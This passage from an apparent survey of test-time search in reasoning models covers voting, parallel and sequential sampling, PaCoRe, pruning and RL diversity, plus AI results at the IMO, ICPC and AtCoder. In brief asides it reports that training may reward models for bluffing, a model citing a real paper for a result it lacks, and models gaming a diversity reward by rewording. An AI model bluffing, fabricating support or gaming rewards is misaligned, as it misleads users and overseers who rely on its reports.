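### Voting and picking the best

A system that must submit a single answer, as a contestant does, needs a way to choose among its attempts. Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, selects the most common answer.

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of voters choose between two options, and each independently picks the correct one with probability p. Adding two voters can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides. In that case, the existing majority was right with probability p. The probability that it was wrong and both new voters correct it is (1 − p)p², and the probability that it was right and both new voters overturn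 it is p(1 − p)². The correction is more likely than the error if p is above one half, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, it becomes almost certain to be wrong.

An AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, so the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. As attempts accumulate, each answer's share of the vote settles near its probability, so the most probable answer wins. Suppose p is 0.3 and the most common wrong answer has probability 0.1. Of 100 attempts, about 30 give the right answer and about 10 give that wrong one, so the vote is almost certainly right. If the most common wrong answer instead has probability 0.35, the vote converges on that answer. The right answer still beats it about a quarter of the time with 100 attempts, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000. Coverage after ten attempts is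 97% in both cases.

On a whole test, then, the score from voting levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. The attempts are independent in that none affects another, but they all come from one model and share its misconceptions, whereas the members of a human jury have at least learned different things.

Best-of-N selection scores each of N attempts and takes the one with the highest score. How well it works depends on the scorer, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested Codex-S, an early programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, at least one passed all the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the attempt with the highest average probability per token according to the model, the score was 44.5%, so most of the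 gain from repeated attempts depended on using the tests to choose.

### Why attempts made in a chain do worse

Sequential sampling tends to do worse than parallel sampling in practice, even though each attempt can build on the ones before it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and the openly available Qwen3, on the 30 AIME questions and on 167 programming problems. For parallel sampling in mathematics, they drew 64 answers to each question and took votes among random subsets. For sequential sampling, they asked the model to answer again for up to eight rounds and scored the latest answer. The model saw only its previous answer in one version and all its earlier answers in another.

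Parallel sampling did best in both mathematics and programming. Chains that included only the model's last answer did slightly better than chains that included everything. In mathematics, the plain instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous response.

To test whether parallel sampling did better because of the vote, the researchers applied the same vote to the answers in each chain. In mathematics, this smoothed the curve but did not raise it. They also tried an ideal selector that always picks a correct answer if there is one, and the gap remained or widened. A better selector cannot help a chain that never reaches the right answer. In programming, selection narrowed the gap because some chains had reached a correct program and then broken it.

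Another possible cause is the extra text that the model has to read. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated computer code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt without the extra text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. Chains that include only the last answer have inputs about as short as those in parallel sampling, yet still do worse. Unrelated code is easier to ignore than a plausible earlier solution, so the test with code rules out the length of the extra text as the cause, but not its content.

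Their remaining explanation is that a model explores less once it has seen an earlier answer, and most of the evidence supports it. Models wrote much shorter reasoning traces later in a chain, in some cases under 2,000 tokens on average. One AIME problem is to count the triples of positive integers up to 3^6 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3^7, and give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In its seventh attempt, Qwen3-14B assumed that the sums of cubes were spread evenly over all remainders modulo 3^7, which would give 3^11 triples, and answered 147 instead of the correct 735. Its eighth attempt repeated the argument almost word for word.

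The researchers also measured how similar the attempts were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Attempts in a chain were more alike than parallel ones for every model tested. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model that has found the right answer should repeat it. In a more informative experiment, the researchers showed each model the errors from every test its program had failed, including tests that are normally hidden. Chains then caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models, which suggests that those models could use a specific reason to change their answers.

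Gu and colleagues found that induction heads in Qwen3-14B were active while the model wrote a new answer, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help to copy what came next. Their activity fits the copying explanation, but the researchers did not switch them off to see whether exploration recovered.

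The comparison also holds the number of answers equal, but not the amount of computation. Later attempts in a chain were shorter, so the chains used fewer tokens, and parallel sampling's advantage may come partly from its larger token budget.

### PaCoRe: sharing conclusions between rounds

Parallel attempts avoid copying one another, but they also cannot use one another's results. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds later rounds that read the results of earlier ones. The researchers wanted to get around the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A single attempt has to stop when its reasoning trace fills the window, even if more computation is available. Their model is small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

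At the highest setting, the model starts with 32 independent attempts at the problem. Software keeps only the final conclusion of each attempt and discards the reasoning trace, a step the researchers call compaction. The model then receives the problem with the 32 conclusions and makes four new attempts, which can compare, combine or reject them. Software compacts these four attempts in the same way, and the model reads their conclusions with the problem before making one last attempt, which provides the answer. The 37 attempts use about 1.8 million tokens per HMMT problem, but no attempt reads more than the problem and 32 short conclusions.

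The step that combines earlier conclusions needed special training. Without it, the model tended to ignore those conclusions on programming tasks and start from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each training example consisted of a problem and 16 to 24 earlier conclusions. In mathematics, the researchers kept only problems on which fewer than nine in 24 of these conclusions were right. Choosing the most common answer would often fail on such problems, so the model had to learn a better way to combine the conclusions.

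The results on HMMT were as follows. The votes use attempts by the model from which the PaCoRe training started.

| System | Attempts per problem | Tokens per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 16,000 | 93.2% |
| Starting model | 1 | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Starting model, vote | 4 | 193,000 | 82.3% |
| Starting model, vote | 16 | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| Starting model, vote | 64 | 3.1 million | 85.1% |
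| Starting model, vote | 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, low | 4 + 1 | 243,000 | 88.1% |
| PaCoRe, medium | 16 + 1 | 869,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, high | 32 + 4 + 1 | 1.8 million | 94.5% |

The accuracy of voting levels off near 85% after 16 attempts, as expected if the starting model's most common answer is wrong on about 15% of the problems. PaCoRe's medium setting scores eight points higher than voting over 256 attempts and uses a fourteenth of the tokens. However, PaCoRe's model also had extra training, which may account for some of the gain. A vote among the trained model's own attempts would show how much comes from sharing conclusions.

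PaCoRe's results are consistent with the copying that Gu and colleagues found, even though PaCoRe also shows the model earlier answers. Those answers come from separate attempts, so they often disagree, and the model has been trained to choose between them. When Hu and colleagues ran their system as a chain, with one attempt per round, it gained less from the same number of attempts. When they passed on full reasoning traces instead of conclusions, extra computation made the results worse.

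### Finding a right answer among wrong ones

A vote cannot produce a correct answer if every attempt is wrong. Hu and colleagues report that their model sometimes can, and that it did so more often as training went on. They take this as evidence that the model builds correct solutions out of faulty ones, but it could also be solving more of the problems from scratch. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised another model's score on a programming benchmark from 66% to 74%, so training on these problems helps even without messages to combine.

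Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more useful comparison in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*. A vote uses only the final answers, so it discards correct steps in attempts that went wrong later. Their system briefly trains a small set of added parameters on eight complete reasoning traces, and the adjusted model then answers the question without the traces as input. With eight wrong traces for every AIME 2025 question, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 69.5% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 32.9% when the untrained model was given the traces as text.

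The model scored 71.7% when it ignored the traces and reasoned at length. Across ten benchmarks, the system scored 4.5 points lower than these fresh attempts when all eight traces were wrong, and about 10 points higher when some were right. Learning from wrong attempts works better here than reading them, but for this model it was no better than starting again.

### What the comparison with GPT-5 leaves out

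On HMMT 2025, PaCoRe scored 94.5% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 93.2%, so a small model can match a leading one on this contest if it searches enough. The usual HMMT 2025 set has 30 problems, which makes the 1.3-point lead less than half a problem. On AIME 2025, PaCoRe scored 93.7% and GPT-5 93.5%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking reached 95.3% with one attempt. GPT-5 scored well above PaCoRe on programming (83.5% to 78.2%) and on a broad set of expert questions (26.0% to 16.0%).

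PaCoRe also used about 112 times as many tokens as GPT-5. But computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses, so a small model needs less for each token. GPT-5 would have to use about 900 billion parameters per token for its single attempt to need as much computation as PaCoRe's 37 attempts. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count, so nobody outside the company can say which system used less computation.

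The token total is also a poor measure of waiting time. The 32 attempts can run at once on enough hardware, but the three rounds have to run one after another. At about 48,500 tokens per attempt, a user waits for about 146,000 tokens in sequence, nine times the length of GPT-5's attempt, although a small model usually writes faster. The total also leaves out training, for which the researchers generated more than 700,000 long attempts, with 1,024 responses in each of 700 steps.

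GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, so the experiment compares a small model that searches widely with a larger one that does not. It does not show what GPT-5 would score with the same 37 attempts and a good way of combining them.

### Making parallel attempts cheaper or faster

Many parallel attempts go wrong near the beginning but still use as many tokens as the good ones. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, stop such attempts early. Their system pauses 64 attempts after 2,048 tokens and uses a small trained add-on to predict from the model's internal state which ones will succeed. It then finishes only the eight it rates most likely to succeed.

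With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this pruning cut the tokens per HMMT problem from 911,000 to 216,000. The attempts it kept were right 52.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for all 64. Pruning can also improve the final answer because fewer bad attempts reach the vote. In tests that kept half of the attempts, it raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90% for the same amount of computation. The add-on directs computation to the attempts that look promising, roughly as AlphaGo's first network does with moves.

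A model can also branch within a single attempt. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between subtasks, which all have to be finished, and trials, which are competing guesses. In one example, a model plays the Game of 24 with 6, 9, 9 and 10. It tries to make a 4 to multiply by the 6, tries several other combinations, and eventually finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The model wrote these trials one after another, but none depended on the others.

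Zhang and colleagues classified the steps that could have run in parallel in traces from nine models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up more than half of these steps for every model. The figures for the four commercial models are based on summaries because the full traces are hidden. The researchers then trained a model to mark parallel branches so that software could run them at the same time. On contest mathematics, this made answers about 1.7 times faster with similar accuracy. The gain is modest, partly because the model still has to wait for the longest branch and write the steps that join the branches.

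### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

Every method in this section depends on attempts differing from one another, but there is a long-standing trade-off between variety and the quality of a single answer. For one model Chen and colleagues tested in 2021, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes attempts more varied.

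Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning creates a similar trade-off. They tested models before and after such training, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

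*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives an invented example of how such curves can cross. One model solves three problems with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.001, and another solves them with probabilities 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Their average success rates with one attempt are 53% and 13%. By the coverage formula, the second model overtakes the first at 11 attempts, and after 100 it covers 99.8% of the problems while the first covers 70%. If reinforcement learning makes likely solutions more likely and unlikely ones rarer, it moves a model from the second pattern towards the first.

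Yue and colleagues conclude from this, and from the probabilities the original models assign to the trained models' solutions, that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which is training on a stronger model's traces, did add new solutions.

Coverage is a risky measure of ability when answers are short. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 guesses. So the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On a set of school word problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the numbers were five of six and four of six, with one unclear case left out. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, though the sample is small.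 The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is harder to defend. Whether a model "can" solve a problem always depends on the number of attempts, since any answer has some tiny probability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (a planned order of training tasks) can take a model beyond its original abilities. If that is right, the limit comes from how developers have used reinforcement learning rather than from the method itself.

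Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, accept that reinforcement learning narrows the range and propose replacing it with evolution strategies. This method makes slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, scores each copy on the task, and shifts the model towards the noise that scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (score × noise)

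Each copy's score is relative to the other copies' scores, and α sets the step size. Reinforcement learning directly raises the probability of particular successful texts. Evolution strategies instead favour parameters that still work when slightly disturbed, which the researchers believe preserves more variety. They tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the school word problems, models trained with evolution strategies usually overtook those trained by reinforcement learning from the second attempt onwards, and they did not fall below the original models with more attempts.

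A model could also keep its range by learning less. A company post with the same title, Cognizant AI Lab's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), addresses this by counting the problems that one model gained and lost on three mathematics benchmarks. After training with evolution strategies, the model solved 84 problems that the original had failed to solve and lost 24 that the original had solved. After reinforcement learning, it gained 52 and lost 106. These counts support the claim that reinforcement learning narrows coverage overall, but the 52 gains suggest that it also lets the model solve some problems the original could not, at least within the number of attempts the researchers made.

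The researchers work for the company that is developing the method. For the larger models, they compared their own training with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had released. According to the post, evolution strategies did not perform better in every combination of model and benchmark.

Others keep reinforcement learning and change the reward. Hayes and colleagues review one such method, which trains a model to produce varied candidates. It improves coverage but worsens performance on single attempts. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) work with models that write several lines of reasoning within one attempt. One model was trained only on whether its final answer was right. When another model rated the similarity of pairs of its lines, 62% of pairs scored at least 0.9 out of 1. This figure comes from a single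 stage of training, so it does not show how similar the lines were before.

As a remedy, Qian and colleagues add a reward when two lines of reasoning begin with different words. To limit the harm to accuracy, they apply it in only two of every ten training steps. They report that this method outperforms earlier ones of its kind on contest mathematics. As they acknowledge, two lines can open differently and still follow the same strategy, so a model can earn part of the reward by rewording its first sentence.

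## The Mathematical Olympiad and the programming world finals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the leading programming finals use new problems for each contest, so a model that enters on time cannot have seen the official solutions in training. People and machines work on the same problems within a time limit, which provides the human baseline that the AIME and HMMT studies lacked. However, the contests do not restrict how much a machine searches in that time.

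### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Each country sends up to six secondary-school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They sit two papers on successive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants have to write complete proofs, so graders cannot simply check a number against an official answer. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025), who graded at both contests, describes the marking. Before the exam, the organisers decide how many points to give for typical kinds of progress. Afterwards, the leaders of each team read their students' solutions and agree the scores with graders called coordinators.

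The best-known machine entries worked under quite different conditions.

| Year | System | Points | Graders | Time | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two mathematicians | Two to three days | Experts translated the problems into formal languages |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | IMO coordinators | 4.5 hours a paper | General hints and a collection of worked solutions |
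| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Three former medallists | 4.5 hours a paper | No tools or internet |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | IMO organisers | A set limit, after the students' exam | No human intervention |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers | A set limit, after the students' exam | No human intervention |

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It could therefore try many steps and keep only those that Lean accepted. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the translation work and days of computation this required. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the solutions. The 28 points were one short of a gold medal. A student who needed three days would have scored much less within the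 contest's time limit, so the comparison with silver medallists applies to the proofs but not to the speed.

A year later, Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, directly from the official problems and within the students' time limit. Google had given it extra training on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems. Students also study past solutions and learn general tips, but they cannot take a collection of solutions into the exam. The coordinators marked Deep Think's proofs by the same criteria as the students', so the score is independent evidence. However, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, the IMO's review did not cover the system or how Google ran it, so we have only Google's account of how long Deep Think took and what help it had.

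OpenAI claimed the same score but had not used the official grading. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* describes Luong's objection that OpenAI's graders did not have the IMO's marking guidelines. The objection mattered because the threshold for gold that year was 35 points, and losing one point would have lowered OpenAI's result to silver. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians can at least check them.

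Neither system used tools such as a programming environment, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. Both failed on problem 6. Willison notes that only 6 of the 630 contestants earned full marks on that problem and another 55 earned partial credit, so about 90% scored zero. Five students solved every problem and finished ahead of both systems.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI systems had scored a perfect 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 students also scored 42, so the AI systems tied with the best students. Two of the seven were on the United States team, according to the IMO's official results.

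The 2026 ban on human intervention also covered choosing among several solutions from the same system, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). This matters because a mathematician who picked the best of a hundred proofs would be a very good verifier. A system could still make a hundred attempts if it did the choosing itself, and neither company has released enough detail to compare how many attempts the systems made or how much computation they used. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family, but a light model can still use a lot of computation, as with PaCoRe.

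Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four more models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), agents based on Anthropic's model Claude marked the proofs. These scores are weaker evidence because a model that marks proofs may overlook the same gaps as the model that wrote them.

### What Google discloses about Deep Think

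Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computation on a question, through a method Google calls "parallel thinking". Luong and Lockhart's one-sentence description is that the model explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers. A vote among the solutions would help little here, since two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match.

Google gave a little more detail two months later, after a programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, write that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then revise their solutions using all the attempts. This resembles PaCoRe, in which later attempts use the conclusions of earlier ones. But Google has not disclosed the cost, how many agents ran, how long each one worked, whether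 they read one another's full reasoning or only a summary, or how the final answer was chosen. So nobody outside the company can tell what a single attempt would have scored, or how much of the 35 points came from the parallel search.

Google has published how Deep Think's score changes with computation, though only in relative terms. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two versions on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems in the style of the Olympiad. Each version ran once per problem at each level of computation, without tools, and human experts marked the proofs. The scores rose as computation grew by orders of magnitude and then levelled off. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the computation. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep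 Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that the January version reached about 90% with enough computation.

The cost fell a hundredfold in six months, so a contest score is a poor guide to what the same performance will cost a year later. The drop also shows that training can replace a lot of search.

The newer version also solved problem 6 from 2025. It solved the two 2024 problems that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had missed, problem 5 completely and problem 3 with a minor mistake. Feng and colleagues point out that the 2024 problems may have been in the model's training data, and that the 2025 problems had been public for six months. They label the computation settings that solved the 2024 problems as powers of two, apparently 128 and 256 times a base amount, but do not state the base amount.

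The Deep Think that Google released to subscribers in August 2025 was faster than the version that won gold, but it reached only bronze level on that year's problems in the company's own evaluation. The gold-medal version could take hours over a problem, so subscribers were getting a smaller search.

### Aletheia's loop

Feng and colleagues have published the design of Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Deep Think. Its generator, verifier and reviser each make their own calls to a Gemini model. The generator writes a candidate solution, and the verifier reads it. If the solution looks correct, Aletheia returns it. If it needs minor fixes, the reviser changes it and the verifier reads it again. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The loop runs until the verifier approves a solution or Aletheia reaches a preset limit on attempts and reports that it has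 failed.

The verifier works in ordinary language, so it can make mistakes that Lean would not. Its design is based on the observation that models find more errors in a proof when they read it separately from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing when it does not know the answer, or that a long reasoning trace may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

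The loop also differs from the chains of repeated answers that Gu and colleagues tested, in which models tended to copy their earlier attempts. Aletheia revises a solution only when the verifier rates it as nearly right, and discards it otherwise. This may prevent some of the copying, but Feng and colleagues did not test that.

Aletheia scored 93% on the same 30 Olympiad-style problems, and 95% with a newer Gemini model. It returned a solution to 29 problems, and those solutions earned 96% of the available marks. Its lead over Deep Think's 90% amounts to about one problem, so the more useful finding is that Aletheia used less computation than Deep Think did at its largest settings. However, Feng and colleagues could not set the amount of computation in advance, because the number of rounds depends on the verifier.

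The loop made more difference on a harder internal test of doctoral-level exercises. Deep Think's score rose unevenly to about 38% as its computation grew, while Aletheia reached about 46%. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the exercises, and more than 82% of its answers were right. A system that leaves some questions blank may be more useful to a mathematician who has to read every proof than one that answers them all and is usually wrong.

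A similar loop can improve publicly available models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes earlier work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with a cycle of checking and refining, and did much worse without it.

Research problems are harder for the verifier to check because a proof may depend on results from many papers. Web search reduced invented citations but left subtler errors. In one case the model cited a real paper from 1976 for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. Even so, Aletheia worked out a set of constants in arithmetic geometry without human help, using techniques from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem. People wrote the final paper because they believe only a person can take responsibility for its contents.

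Google also ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It solved four on its own. Feng and colleagues rate the novelty of three of these solutions as negligible and the fourth as minor, and most turned out to be elementary. A separate test, First Proof, used ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs, and experts judged about five of OpenAI's to be correct.

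### Choosing programs by running them

In a programming contest, a program has to give the right output on hidden tests within time and memory limits. The problem statement includes a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. A system can run its candidate programs on these samples before submitting, which takes less compute and is more reliable than asking a model to read a proof. But the samples are usually small, so a program can pass them and still fail the hidden tests.

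DeepMind's AlphaCode shows how much this check can help when single attempts are poor. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs for a problem. Software ran them on the examples and discarded those that failed, typically more than 99%. Thousands of programs could still remain, but AlphaCode was allowed only ten submissions.

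To choose the ten, the software ran the programs on new test inputs written by a second model. The correct outputs were unknown, but the software could group programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each of the largest groups, in effect taking a vote on what the programs do. Correct programs should agree on every valid input, whereas incorrect ones can fail in many different ways, so a large group is more likely to be correct.

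AlphaCode finished on average in about the top 54% of participants across ten past contests on the website Codeforces. It matched a middling competitor by making up for weak reasoning with a million attempts.

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests how much of this sampling and selection a stronger model still needs. A version of its o1 model attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. For each part of a problem, the system sampled 10,000 programs, grouped them by their outputs on generated inputs, and ranked them with a scoring function. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. When the researchers let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for gold. With the higher limit,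 the official judge did the selection, so much of the shortfall came from the system failing to select good programs it had already generated.

A later model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions and without the hand-designed strategy. The researchers still sampled in parallel, but they drew about a thousand programs per problem, roughly a thousandth of AlphaCode's maximum, and submitted the 50 for which the model had used the most computation. In its reasoning, o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple program that tries every possibility, and compared its output with that of a faster program. It therefore did some of the checking that AlphaCode's engineers had to build separately from their model.

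### The 2025 collegiate finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. At the world finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google's Deep Think solved 10.

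OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF format as the teams and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote the programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, each wrong submission to a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's total time, so the eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes. OpenAI's system would still have come first, because the ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved before it considers time. The system could run code during the contest but had no internet access, as Willison confirmed with an OpenAI researcher.

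Google's entry started ten minutes after the teams and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng give its total time as 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. The total can exceed the contest's five hours because it adds together the time from the start of the contest to each solution.

Both systems solved problem C, which no human team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or anything in between, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a numerical priority. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard method finds the best flow by combining the answers to smaller parts of the problem, so the program only had to search the priorities. The possible values form a bowl-like shape, so it could find the lowest point by repeatedly discarding the part of the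 range that could not contain it. As in Newell and Simon's account, much of the gain came from a better problem space rather than from trying more possibilities.

### The AtCoder finals

The Japanese website AtCoder holds annual finals in two divisions, each for 12 of the world's strongest programmers. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem too large to solve exactly, such as planning a factory's production. A system can usually score its own candidate programs on sample cases, and these scores suit a long search because they show how much better one program is than another, not just whether it passes.

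In 2025 an OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic final but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's shorter heuristic contests that December, placing ahead of 804 people in four hours. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, puts the cost at roughly $1,300, mostly for calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. However, CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and that its overall rating would put it 66th among active users.

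At the 2026 finals, OpenAI's system won both divisions. In the heuristic task, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a stage divided into a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 required levels of brightness. They could change parts at most 200 times, so they needed a layout that could produce many levels with few changes. 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* that the system came close to the maximum score, with about seven times the points of the best human.

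The points depend on how the organisers chose to reward accuracy, so a sevenfold score does not mean sevenfold skill. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the result, which is a more meaningful estimate. The organisers had picked a problem they expected to favour people, so the loss is harder to blame on the task.

The algorithm division was a harder test for the machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system took about three hours to solve one of the five problems and nearly six hours, with five wrong submissions, to solve another. It solved all five for 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. An OpenAI researcher said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. Without figures for that computation,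 it is hard to tell whether the last two problems took better reasoning than earlier models had or just a longer search.

### How fair the match is

A time limit is less useful for comparing reasoning than for testing whether a solution can be ready by the end of the day. At Simon and Newell's rate of ten states of knowledge a minute, a student could consider about 2,700 states in a 4.5-hour Olympiad paper, or 900 per problem. A system that ran a thousand attempts in parallel could do 4,500 hours of work in that time. No company has disclosed how many attempts its Olympiad entry made, so the actual figure could be much lower or higher.

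ICPC teams can search in parallel to some extent, but each team shares one computer, so while one member types or tests a program, the other two have to work on paper. The one-computer rule makes sense in a contest between teams, since every team faces it, but it puts people at a disadvantage against Gemini, whose agents could each run code. Giving each student a computer would probably save teams time, but it might not have helped with problem C, where the main difficulty was finding the right representation.

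The comparison with "the best human" is biased the other way, toward people, because it gives them the benefit of many attempts. The winner of the 2025 ICPC finals was the best of 139 teams, and the five students who beat the machines at that year's IMO were the best of 630. Picking the best result after the contest is close to measuring coverage, as the term is used for models. The ICPC teams' combined coverage was 11 of 12 problems, the same as the winner's score, since no team solved problem C. OpenAI therefore still leads when the comparison pools every team's solutions. At the 2025 IMO, by contrast, the students between them solved all six problems, while each machine solved five.

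The largest gap in the evidence is what these entries cost. Sakana is the only company here that has published its contest bill, which was $1,300 for an agent that bought its model calls from other firms. OpenAI and Google have not published how much computing their gold-medal entries used. Their results show what a company with a very large supply of computers can do in a few hours, but not that a model needs less work than a person to reach the same solution, or that a customer could afford the same search.

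Companies also choose which results to announce. A laboratory can enter quietly and not disclose a bad score, so a list of announced medals will overstate how well such systems do on average. Live exhibitions are better evidence because failures are public, as when OpenAI lost to Dębiak in 2025. Even live exhibitions can favour the company, though. OpenAI sponsored the 2026 AtCoder event, which gave it an interest in the spectacle but not control over the scores. Contest organisers could reduce the problem by registering systems in advance and publishing every score, along with the number of attempts and the computation used. Attempts and computation matter more now that several systems have full marks at the Olympiad and can't be ranked by their scores there.

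## ARC-AGI puzzles, human panels and the cost of a score

The ARC-AGI tests compare machines with members of the public on puzzles that need no special knowledge, whereas contests compare them with some of the world's best students and programmers. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, also publishes the cost of many of its runs.

### How the puzzles work

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the input into the output. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, these grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

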